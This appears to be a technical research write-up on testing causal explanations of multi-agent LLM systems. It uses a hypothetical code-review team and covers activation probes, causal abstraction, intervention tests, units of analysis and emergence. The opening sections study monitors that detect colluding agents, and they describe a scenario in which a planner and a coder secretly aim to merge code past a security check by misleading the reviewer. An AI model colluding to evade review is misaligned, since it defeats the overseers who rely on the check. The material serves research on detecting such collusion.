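Removing the instruction gives both probes unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the drop. But the second probe kept more of its accuracy, so the activations probably contain some information about the decision itself. In another test, the researchers trained the model to have the goal of colluding and left the instruction out of every prompt. The probes still identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have been detecting some other trace of that training.

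Collusion is easier to detect after the vote than before it. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detects nothing before it. For language models that read the discussion, AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote, partly because in 57% of attempts no colluder had yet argued for the option in public.

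With thresholds set to flag 1% of honest discussions before the vote, these language models caught 10–25% of attempts, the probe trained on instructed colluders caught 86%, and the probe trained on free choices caught 45%. Activations therefore still seem to provide information that the public text doesn't, but considerably less than the 86% result suggests. A monitor that can read the agents' prompts can find a collusion instruction there without a probe.

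Combining agents' scores added little to detection in this test. Using only the most suspicious agent's score caught 86% of attempts, while two methods that searched every possible group of colluders caught 85% and 76%. The group methods are more useful for identifying all the suspects. The blackjack colluders had also been instructed to collude, so detection may have transferred almost perfectly to blackjack partly because the detector was picking up the instructions. This would fit the weaker results on collusion that nobody had asked for.

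### Matching activations and shared plans

Suppose a probe finds the goal of getting the change merged without the security check in both the planner and the coder. The agents may have arrived at this goal without agreeing on it, because both may run on the same weights and have read the same request. Honest agents can also coordinate, so a shared plan isn't evidence of bad intent.

Mohsin and Rahman told some agents to push for an option but to act alone. All such agents in a discussion voted for the option in 43% of runs. Colluders, who could coordinate privately if there were two or more of them, all voted for it in 41% of runs. Agents with similar goals can therefore reach the same result without communicating about a plan.

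Rose and colleagues first define collusion as agents communicating and taking harmful actions that would stop if the communication were removed. Their experiments drop the last condition because a monitor can't always rerun the agents. An investigator can rerun the code-review team with the messages between the planner and coder blocked. If the two agents' activations still match, the match comes from their shared prompt or weights. If the match disappears, the messages helped to create it.

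A shared plan, unlike a shared goal, should also make each agent's behaviour depend on what the other does. The investigator could steer the planner towards a different way of getting the change merged and see whether the coder adapts its part after reading the new message. This would be stronger evidence than any similarity between their activations, but a coder that only follows instructions would also adapt. A stronger test would make the planner fail at its part, for example by deleting its note to the reviewer. If the coder then writes the missing claim itself, and does so less often in runs where it never received the planner's messages, the two agents are coordinating on the result. The probes can't show whether the plan then belongs to the pair or to each agent separately.

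## Testing a high-level description of the whole system

"The coordinator follows the majority of the reviewers" describes a team without mentioning any feature, circuit or token. Such a description can fit every run in the log and still wrongly predict what happens when someone changes the team. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model makes the right predictions about a more detailed one. Prakash and colleagues used it to test their account of how a single network looks up a character's belief, and investigators can apply the same test to a group of agents.

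### Two routes to one prediction

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the idea with an election. Each of 99 people votes for or against a proposal, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A detailed model has a variable for every vote, while a simpler one keeps only each group's total and the winner.

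There are two ways to predict what an advertisement will do. One can run it in the detailed model and then add up the votes, or run it in the simple model and read off the totals. If both routes give the same probabilities for every permitted intervention, the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one:

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

Here i is an intervention, τ converts detailed states into simple ones, and ω converts interventions.

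Whether a model passes depends on which interventions are permitted. Changing one person's vote has no clear counterpart in the simple model, because the effect on the group's total depends on how that person would otherwise have voted. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, even two completely unrelated models can pass with suitably chosen probabilities. If a description of a team fits the log but nobody has tested it by intervening, it has passed little more than this trivial test.

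Beckers and Halpern therefore define several stricter versions. They expect one of these, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. In it, each simple variable summarises its own separate set of detailed variables, and the test covers every intervention on the simple variables.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) breaks this kind of simplification into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. The paper illustrates the last with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet can be merged into "red" and the variable still predicts the pecking, because the bird pecks at both, but it would no longer do so if red and blue were merged.

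### Swapping values between runs

Researchers test a simple model of a neural network with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, but replace the activations in one part of it with those from a second input, the source. This is activation patching, except that researchers also make the same swap in the simple model to predict the network's output.

One task in *Causal Abstraction* is to decide, given two pairs of shapes, whether both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so the answer is "true", and the first pair doesn't match in the source input. Replacing the base result for the first pair with the source result changes the algorithm's answer to "false". If the network works the same way, copying the values of the corresponding neurons from the source run into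 the base run should also change its answer to "false".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this score does not account for the simple model's variables and causal graph. Two simple models with different inner steps but the same predictions therefore get the same score.

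A network may spread a variable across several neurons instead of storing it in one. Suppose the coordinator's network encodes two votes, a and b (1 for "approve", 0 for "reject"), in two neurons with the values a + b and a − b. In the base run a = 1 and b = 0, so the neurons hold (1, 1). In the source run a = 0 and b = 1, so they hold (1, −1). Copying only a from the source should give a = 0 and b = 0, so the neurons should hold (0, 0). But copying the first neuron from the source changes nothing, and copying the second changes both votes.

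Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which directions to swap. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a version that works like this:

1. Multiply the activations from both runs by an invertible matrix W to get new coordinates.
2. Replace some of the base run's coordinates with the source run's.
3. Convert back with W⁻¹ and finish the forward pass.
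4. Adjust W by gradient descent until the outputs match the simple model's predictions, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

In the example, a suitable W would produce half the sum of the two neurons and half their difference, which are a and b.

### From activations to votes

In the system graph, the simple model's variables can be messages, votes or entries in the notes file. An experimenter can often find them without DAS. For example, the experimenter can find a reviewer's verdict in the log and replace it with a verdict from another run.

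Treating a 300-word review as a vote gives every review with the same verdict the same value. This is safe only if those reviews have the same effect on the coordinator. If plain approvals lead to a merge 95% of the time, but approvals with reservations do so only 50% of the time, the variable needs a third value, "approve with reservations". To check for such differences, the experimenter should run the coordinator ten times on each of ten different approvals, rather than 100 times on one.

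The outcomes are also random. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out because they study deterministic networks, but Beckers and Halpern start from a definition that compares probabilities. For the code-review team, the two routes have to give the same merge rate, but they can differ on whether a particular run ends in a merge.

How much of the team has to run again depends on the claim. Testing a claim about the coordinator's next decision takes a single call per run, but testing whether a bad change eventually reaches the main code also requires running the later rounds. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this argument for games between agents.

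Explaining a system with a voting rule might not count as mechanistic interpretability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) repeats a definition under which valid explanations concern the neural network, not the sampling method or other properties of the system. Whether the explanation counts matters less than the evidence for it, which must meet the same standard as evidence for a circuit.

### Majority or first reviewer?

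Suppose the code-review team now has three reviewers, who read each change separately and send their verdicts to the coordinator. One engineer thinks the coordinator follows the majority, and another thinks it follows the first reviewer. The table lists the eight possible vote patterns, with A for "approve" and R for "reject". The last column gives invented merge rates for a coordinator that follows neither rule exactly.

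| Votes | Majority rule | First-reviewer rule | Actual merge rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Merge | Merge | 95% |
| AAR | Merge | Merge | 90% |
| ARA | Merge | Merge | 90% |
| RAA | Merge | Don't merge | 60% |
| ARR | Don't merge | Merge | 30% |
| RAR | Don't merge | Don't merge | 10% |
| RRA | Don't merge | Don't merge | 10% |
| RRR | Don't merge | Don't merge | 5% |

The two rules give different results only on RAA and ARR. If each reviewer approves 70% of the time and they vote independently, these patterns occur in 14.7% and 6.3% of runs, or 21% together. But reviewers that share weights and read the same change won't vote independently. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that agents' errors can be highly correlated because of shared training, shared prompts and their influence on one another. If the reviewers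 all vote the same way in 90% of runs and vote independently in the rest, the two patterns occur in only 2.1% of runs. A coordinator that always followed the majority would then match the first-reviewer rule in about 98% of logged runs.

An intervention can produce the missing patterns. The experimenter has each reviewer assess the same code change many times and sorts the reviews by verdict. Replacing the first review in an AAA run with one of that reviewer's rejections gives RAA, and replacing the first review in an RRR run with one of that reviewer's approvals gives ARR. All the reviews concern the same change, so the coordinator doesn't receive a verdict about different code.

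Both patterns are necessary. Three yes-or-no votes allow 2⁸ = 256 rules, and the six patterns on which the engineers agree leave four of them:

- merge if the majority approves;
- merge if the first reviewer approves;
- merge if the first reviewer approves or both others do;
- merge if the first reviewer and at least one other approve.

RAA alone can't distinguish the first rule from the third, or the second from the fourth.

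Suppose the coordinator follows one of these rules as reliably as in the earlier examples, merging 90% of the time when the rule favours a merge and 20% of the time otherwise. Then 20 calls are enough to identify the rule. The experimenter runs each pattern ten times and classifies it as a "merge" pattern if the coordinator merges at least six times. The chance of choosing the wrong rule is then about 1% at most.

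"First reviewer" could mean the first review in the coordinator's prompt or a particular agent. If the same agent's review always comes first, the test can't distinguish the two meanings, so the experimenter should repeat it with the reviews in a different order. Repeating it on several code changes is also sensible, because the coordinator might follow the majority on a spelling fix but defer to one reviewer on a security check.

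### Setting a tolerance

The coordinator in the table doesn't follow any of the four rules exactly. It leans towards the majority but gives the first reviewer extra weight. Geiger and colleagues handle such cases with approximate abstraction, which requires four choices: a measure of how much the results of the two routes differ, a probability distribution over the interventions, a way to combine the differences into one number, and a cutoff.

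The choice of interventions can make a wrong rule look accurate. If a coordinator always follows the majority, the first-reviewer rule gets an IIA of 75% when the experimenter tests all eight patterns equally often, but 0% on the two patterns where the two rules give different results.

When outcomes are random, IIA also doesn't separate errors in the description from randomness in the system. For the coordinator in the table, the majority rule scores 85% over the eight patterns and the first-reviewer rule scores 77.5%. No rule that predicts a single outcome for each pattern can score above 85%, because the coordinator doesn't always make the same decision on the same pattern. The majority rule therefore gets the highest possible score, even though it doesn't capture that a rejection from the first reviewer lowers the merge rate from 95% to 60% when the other two approve.

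A fairer version of the majority rule would predict one merge rate when most reviewers approve and another when most reject. Simple averaging gives best-fitting rates of about 84% and 14%. These differ from the true rates by 10 percentage points on average, but by 24 points for RAA. With a tolerance of ten points, the description would pass if judged by the average gap but fail if judged by the largest. Geiger and colleagues note that earlier work used the largest gap.

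Which one to use depends on the decision. Someone who wants to forecast how many changes the team will merge can average the gaps, weighted by how often each pattern occurs. Someone who wants to know whether the first reviewer can block a bad change should look at RAA, even if that pattern is rare.

The tolerance also has to be larger than the measurement error. Two batches of 100 runs of the same pattern, with a true merge rate of 60%, typically differ by several points, so a five-point tolerance would be too small for batches of that size. Measuring any merge rate to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 385 runs, or about 3,100 for all eight patterns. Measuring to within ten points takes about a quarter as many.

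The experimenter should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, and the plausible range for each gap should lie entirely within it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since almost any description would pass a very small test. A list of all eight merge rates would fit perfectly but simplify nothing. With 20 reviewers, the list would have more than a million rows.

### Can a flexible map fit anything?

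The matrix W in DAS restricts the search to linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, a map can match essentially any algorithm to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the activations at each layer still identify the input and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any required output. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute the algorithm's next step from the activations and set new activations that produce that result, so the map itself does the computation that the network is supposed to be doing.

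Their experiments suggest that this worry also applies in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible non-linear map, a simple algorithm for the task reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. It also fitted small trained models that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the algorithm came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

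The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. But their experiments measured accuracy on inputs held out from training, so testing on new data doesn't fully solve the problem. Allowing only linear maps rules out the worst cases, but this assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways.

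In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied representations in which each concept has its own block of numbers. Reversible changes within blocks preserve every constructive abstraction built on them, provided that the map between blocks and concepts changes to match. In a small synthetic experiment, they transferred interventions between two separately learned representations. Such transfers might eventually help with agents that run on different networks.

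The objection mostly doesn't apply to the vote variable. The investigator can set its map before any run, and the map only reads one word, so it can't work out the majority by itself.

If a language model labels the messages, its labels can make a misleading description fit the system. Suppose the labeller reads all three reviews and marks as "decisive" one that agrees with the majority. The description "the coordinator follows the decisive review" would then perfectly fit a coordinator that follows the majority, even though it seems to say that the coordinator defers to one reviewer. To prevent this, the labeller should see one review at a time and never see the outcome.

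### Several explanations with a perfect score

Even with restricted maps, the best explanation may not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. This function is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for explanations that passed the usual tests:

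- Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that reproduced its outputs perfectly. Each had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates on average.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested only two ways of computing XOR. Both fitted, with 159 perfect mappings between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, so networks that do many things might have fewer valid explanations. The researchers couldn't search a large network in full, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of one that recognises handwritten digits.

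They also discuss whether it matters that several explanations can do equally well. One could accept any explanation that predicts behaviour and lets people control that behaviour. Preferring the simplest doesn't settle the question, since several may be equally simple, and it seems arbitrary to reject a very different explanation because it uses one more neuron. A stricter test could require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

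Message-level descriptions reduce this problem but don't remove it. The log usually shows where each vote is, so there are fewer places to search. Testing all eight patterns also shows which votes lead to a merge, but not how the coordinator reaches its decision. It might count the approvals, or it might follow the first two reviewers if they agree and the third if they don't. Both procedures give the same answer for all eight patterns, so no experiment on the votes can distinguish them.

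If the coordinator writes "two approvals, one rejection" before it decides, the experimenter can change this count while leaving the reviews alone. A decision that follows the altered count would support the first procedure. If the coordinator writes nothing before deciding, any count would be only in its activations, and the experimenter would have to look for it with DAS, despite that method's problems. The difference between the procedures doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the first reviewer can block a merge.

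### States that never occur

Patching combines parts of two runs, and the combination may be unlike anything the network normally produces. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network whose normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from its centre.

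This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But if the unusual state triggers a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs and happens to give the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this can happen by planting hidden pathways in four language models that had no effect on any of the test prompts. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes depended on the planted pathways when those pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons. Optimising for the predicted answer evidently exploits whatever pathway is available. Checking how far the patched activations were from normal ones didn't help identify these cases, and simple distance measures did worse than chance on this task.

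Real networks may contain few such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only in a deliberately difficult test that prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to hold the real signal. The low figures are not conclusive, because the detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range.

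Text has no halfway point between "approve" and "reject", and a reviewer wrote each review in the voting test, but the combination of reviews can still be abnormal. If the three reviewers never disagree in practice, RAA never occurs. If the test presents RAA anyway, the coordinator might ask for a fourth review, an outcome that neither engineer's rule includes. That response would be irrelevant to a past merge but useful to someone planning to replace one of the reviewers with a different model.

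Because the reviews are readable text, the investigator can spot contradictions, such as "I agree with the approval above" after a review that has been changed to a rejection, and regenerate the later review. The investigator cannot check a patched vector this way.

### Tests on systems with several parts

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, used interchange interventions to test what messages mean in a system of four modules. Each module is a copy of the same half-billion-parameter language model and passes two vectors to the next. Together they solve arithmetic problems modulo 17, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 16. For example, starting from 5, adding 9 gives a running value of 14, and tripling that gives 42, which wraps around to 8.

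Under the simple model of this system, each message affects the answer only through the running value it carries. Replacing a message with one from another problem that also carries a running value of 14 should therefore leave the answer at 8, while replacing it with one that carries a running value of 2 should change the answer to 6.

In six systems whose modules could each read only their own part of the problem, swaps with the same value preserved the answer 94–100% of the time. Swaps with a different value produced the predicted new answer 74–100% of the time. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Only the strongest system met every threshold Marincat had set in advance for these swaps.

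One system in which every module could read the whole problem solved 84% of the hardest new problems, and it failed when Marincat deleted the messages. But swapping in messages with the same value worked only 12–25% of the time, so the messages must have depended on other details of the problem. Showing that a system performs well and needs its messages therefore doesn't show what those messages mean.

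The modules are much simpler than the agents in the code-review team. They learned their messages for this one task, the order of communication was fixed, and Marincat analysed only problems that the systems had solved correctly. The wider study also narrowly missed one of the criteria set in advance, with a median accuracy of 69.88% against a required 70%. The test is still unusually clear because the correct running value is always known.

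Several methods for agents that exchange text use related interventions for other purposes. Zhang and Emu describe earlier work that replaces an agent's text output and tracks how errors and insights spread through teams whose agents are connected in different ways. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. When agents behave randomly, this rule counts steps as responsible too readily. The original team avoids a merge in 31% of fresh runs, so five replacements that changed nothing would still produce at least one run without a merge 84% of the time.

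*DCFA* (2026) has a language model judge how correcting an interaction might have changed the result, and explicitly doesn't claim formal causal inference. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to describing the whole system by building a causal model of each module from that module's records and connecting the models through the events that pass between modules. However, it treats actions the agents chose as interventions. If the coordinator asks for extra tests mainly when a change looks risky, the records will show bad outcomes after extra tests, even if the tests prevented others.

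These methods look for the step responsible for an outcome or predict what will happen next. Testing a stated rule requires writing down its predictions, then creating cases where a rival rule predicts something else.

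## What the units of analysis should be

To test whether the coordinator follows the majority, an experimenter has to treat each reviewer's verdict as one variable. Studying features inside the coordinator's network, or treating the three reviewers as a single panel, would lead to different experiments.

We can compare candidate units by asking whether different investigators can pick out a unit in the same way, whether an experimenter can change it and leave the rest of the system alone, and whether it supports predictions that smaller units don't.

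| Unit | How to pick it out | How to intervene | What it can add to smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A direction in one network's activations | Suppress or strengthen it | Smallest unit considered here |
| Call | One request in the log | Resample it | The whole reply, including random draws |
| Message | Its text in the log | Replace it | Its effect on any reader, including a program or a person |
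| Role | Its instructions | Rewrite them | Behaviour that continues when the model changes |
| Persistent agent | A role and its memory | Edit or reset the memory | Behaviour that depends on earlier calls |
| Subgroup | Strong links between its members | Block those links | Results that no member can produce alone |
| Whole system | A boundary around agents, tools and memory | Change the task or the merge rule | Overall results, such as the merge rate |

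Messages are the easiest units to identify, because the log records where each one starts and ends. Features are harder, since a second transcoder trained on the same network may divide the network's activations differently. The boundaries of persistent agents and subgroups may be unclear even with a complete log.

### Two roles, one model

Suppose the planner and the reviewer run on the same weights. Someone who edits prompts can treat the two roles as separate units, because rewriting the reviewer's instructions does not change the planner. But retraining the model changes both, so anyone predicting the effect of retraining should treat the weights as the unit.

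Suppose a different model takes over as reviewer halfway through a run and inherits the old reviewer's notes, which describe the planner as reliable. To decide whether to count it as the same agent, an experimenter can test each combination of model and notes. Say the original model approves 70% of changes with the notes and 40% without them, while the replacement approves 68% and 42%. The notes then change the approval rate by 26 to 30 percentage points and the choice of model changes it by two, so the reviewer can be treated as the same agent for predicting approvals.

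The answer could be different for another behaviour, such as how the reviewer words its objections. In Gonuguntla's replay experiments, a coding agent usually departed from the log much sooner when a different model took over than when the same model continued, so an agent's behaviour depends on more than its notes and history.

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) treats language agents as the fundamental units of multi-agent systems. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) adds that memory and tools let an agent move part of its thinking onto outside structures. If so, erasing the notes in an agent's memory could change the agent as much as replacing its model.

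### Are calls and wiring enough?

On one view, the calls and the wiring between them completely describe a team, and words like "panel" are shorthand. Each call's output depends on its context, the model's weights and random noise, and the harness determines where that output goes. Anyone who knew all of this could calculate the probability of every possible run without mentioning a group.

This view is easier to test on language models than on people. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can prompt a single agent with a social situation as often as they need to estimate its responses. The agent will respond to the same prompt in the same way in a population. The paper cites recent work that predicted the behaviour of whole populations from such measurements.

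Models playing a simple coordination game can develop collective biases that the individual models lack. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, build on this result and find that the number of agents strongly affects the outcome. These findings seem to be evidence against the view above, but a bias can be absent from each agent and still follow from how the agents respond to one another.

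For example, suppose an agent that has heard nothing chooses A or B equally often. After hearing A, it repeats A 90% of the time. After hearing B, it repeats B 80% of the time. In a chain where each agent hears only the previous agent's choice, the first agent chooses A 50% of the time, the second 55% and the third 58.5%. In a long chain, the share a settles where:

a = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a), so a = 2/3

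The chain is biased toward A even though no single agent is, and the bias grows with the length of the chain. Both effects are predictable from the agents' individual responses and the connections between agents.

Real reviews vary too much for this, so the investigator would first have to sort them into kinds, such as approvals and rejections. The argument from completeness is also too strong, because it would rule out calls as units too. A call can be fully described as hundreds of forward passes, and a forward pass as billions of arithmetic steps. Calls are practical units because they are easy to measure and change, and sometimes the same is true of a subgroup.

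### Thermometers in a building

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room nearly match after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

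The right unit of analysis depends on the timescale of the question. For example, if the temperature in an office building starts out uneven, an observer needs a thermometer in every cubicle for the first hour. Later, when the temperature within each room has evened out, one per room is enough, and eventually one is enough for the whole building.

An investigator could apply this idea to the code-review team by resampling messages to measure how strongly each agent affects the others. Suppose the links have these strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1:

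- planner and coder: 0.6
- reviewer and coordinator: 0.7
- every other pair: 0.1

If links below 0.3 count as weak, the team divides into two pairs. A cutoff of 0.05 leaves it as a single unit, and a cutoff of 0.65 separates the planner from the coder. The cutoff is a choice, but any value between 0.1 and 0.6 gives the same two pairs, so that division reflects the team's structure and not just the chosen cutoff.

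According to a commentary on *The architecture of complexity*, the paper in which Simon made this argument, real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and Simon hoped these would matter less than the others. He had to make an exception for consumers in an economy, who have strong links to most industries. A notes file that every agent reads and writes would need a similar exception.

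### Which parts belong to a mechanism?

In 2007, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a particular behaviour. The part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. The reviewer passes this test for the team's handling of risky code, because silencing the reviewer affects which risky changes the team merges, and giving the team a risky change affects what the reviewer writes. A program that only records the messages fails because switching it off has no effect on the merges, even though its records change with the team's behaviour.

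A weakness of the test is that an experimenter can change what the whole team does only through some part of the team, for example by giving the planner a different request. The planner's message might then explain the reviewer's response without any reference to the team as a whole.

An experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) shows how interventions can pick out a subgroup. Each of four agents received a short arithmetic task and a data store that its prompt described as its own workspace. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation. In one run, one agent could add the digits of its number to get 34, another could get 39 from a different number, and both had to report the product, 1,326. Neither had the other's number, and the prompts didn't mention other agents.

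With a shared store, both agents in the pair submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher built independently, they did so in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store with the same interface, the pair never succeeded in either version. The pair and the store together are therefore a useful unit for predicting success.

Grouping agents only by who read whose data could have suggested the wrong subgroup. In the same run, the two agents with self-contained tasks happened to save their answers under the same name. One of them read the other's answer, 77, judged it wrong and submitted its own, 52. Information had passed between them, although neither needed the other's answer to complete its task.

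Another explanation, at the level of calls, is that every agent's prompt contained the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions of the experiment, removing this instruction reduced the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The instruction explains why the agents used the shared store, while the pair explains why sharing it matters.

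### Groups as agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs and goals and acts on them, and a suitably organised group can do this.

Their main argument uses a puzzle about voting. Suppose the team should merge a change only if it is both correct and safe, and the three reviewers disagree:

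| | Correct? | Safe? | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the three majority answers contradict one another. If the coordinator takes a majority vote on each reason and then applies the merge rule, it merges a change that two of the three reviewers would reject. The group's decision therefore can't be a simple majority of its members' decisions. A group that keeps its judgments consistent over many cases needs views of its own, and an observer may best predict its behavior from its beliefs and goals.

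List and Pettit accept that these views depend entirely on the members and how they are organised. Someone who knew every call and every rule could still predict the merge. The case for treating the group as an agent is that its beliefs and goals may stay the same when its members change, so they can support predictions that still hold when the individual calls are different. A coordinator that applies a fixed formula to three votes is a very weak example of such a group. The example would be stronger if the team also detected when the formula led to bad merges and changed it.

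Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn a similar idea into a causal test. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice, slips the other way 25% of the time, and finds cheese on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives it the cheese with probability:

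0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left gives 0.30. If the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left and the mouse can learn about this, the mouse will switch sides if it is an agent. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, however well it blocks the flow, because it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

To find out what the system is aiming for, the experimenter cuts causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in how slippery the ice is. This would show that it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

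An experimenter could tell the code-review team that another program will now undo any merge that lacks a new test. If the team starts adding tests, it has adapted. But the coder might be doing all the adapting, so the experimenter would then have to tell one agent at a time.

The boundary of the agent may also extend beyond the running system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a team with a fixed harness might count as an agent only when the engineer who maintains it is included.

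Their method is guaranteed to identify the right agents only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change, which language models often fail to do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the further objection that the method can find an agent in one version of a causal model but none in another that differs only in whether it includes variables for the rules that the parts follow. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no test.

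### When a coarser description scores higher

Causal emergence, a theory that Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013, offers a numerical way to choose between levels. It uses effective information, which *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) defines as the mutual information between an experimenter's interventions and their effects. The usual calculation sets the system to each of its possible states equally often:

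effective information = H(effect) − H(effect | intervention)

H is uncertainty in bits. If the result is higher for a coarser description than for a detailed one, the system shows causal emergence.

Suppose a reviewer sends one of four messages each round: "fine", "good", "OK" or "reject". After any of the three approvals, its next message is one of the same three at random. After "reject", it always repeats "reject". If an experimenter sets each message equally often, the next message is equally likely to be any of the four, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Once we know which message was set, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for an approval and zero for "reject", or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

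Grouping the three approvals leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information is now 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher because it discards differences in wording that have no effect.

This result depends partly on how often the experimenter makes each intervention. Approvals make up 75% of the interventions with four messages but only 50% with two groups. If the experimenter uses the four messages but sets "reject" half of the time and each approval a sixth of the time, the detailed description also scores exactly 1 bit. In this example, the coarser description is then simpler but no better as a cause.

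Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. So the effect is not limited to one formula, though its size depends on the measure and the interventions.

Another criticism, according to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), is that the original theory chooses the grouping with the most effective information and doesn't penalise one that misrepresents how the detailed system behaves. Later versions also require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) calls the original theory incomplete, partly because it relied on effective information.

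### Synergy between two agents

Partial information decomposition asks how several sources share the information they carry about an outcome. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Either source alone provides the redundant information. The synergistic part is available only from both together.

Suppose two agents each send the coordinator a random bit, and the coordinator merges a change if the bits differ. The outcome is the XOR of the two bits. If the first agent sends 1, the chance of a merge is still 50%, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Either bit alone therefore carries no information about the outcome, while the two together carry 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

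Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. This would make claims of emergence testable. But in the XOR example, the synergy doesn't show that the two agents form a group, because they may never have communicated and the coordinator alone combines their bits.

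The amount of synergy can also change while the mechanism stays the same. If the second agent always sends 0, the coordinator merges exactly when the first agent sends 1, so the first bit carries all the information and there is no synergy, even though the coordinator still follows the XOR rule. Riedl and Rosas warn that high-order behaviour isn't the same as a high-order mechanism. They recommend supporting claims about mechanisms by removing parts of the system, or by comparing how well models with simple and complex interactions fit the data.

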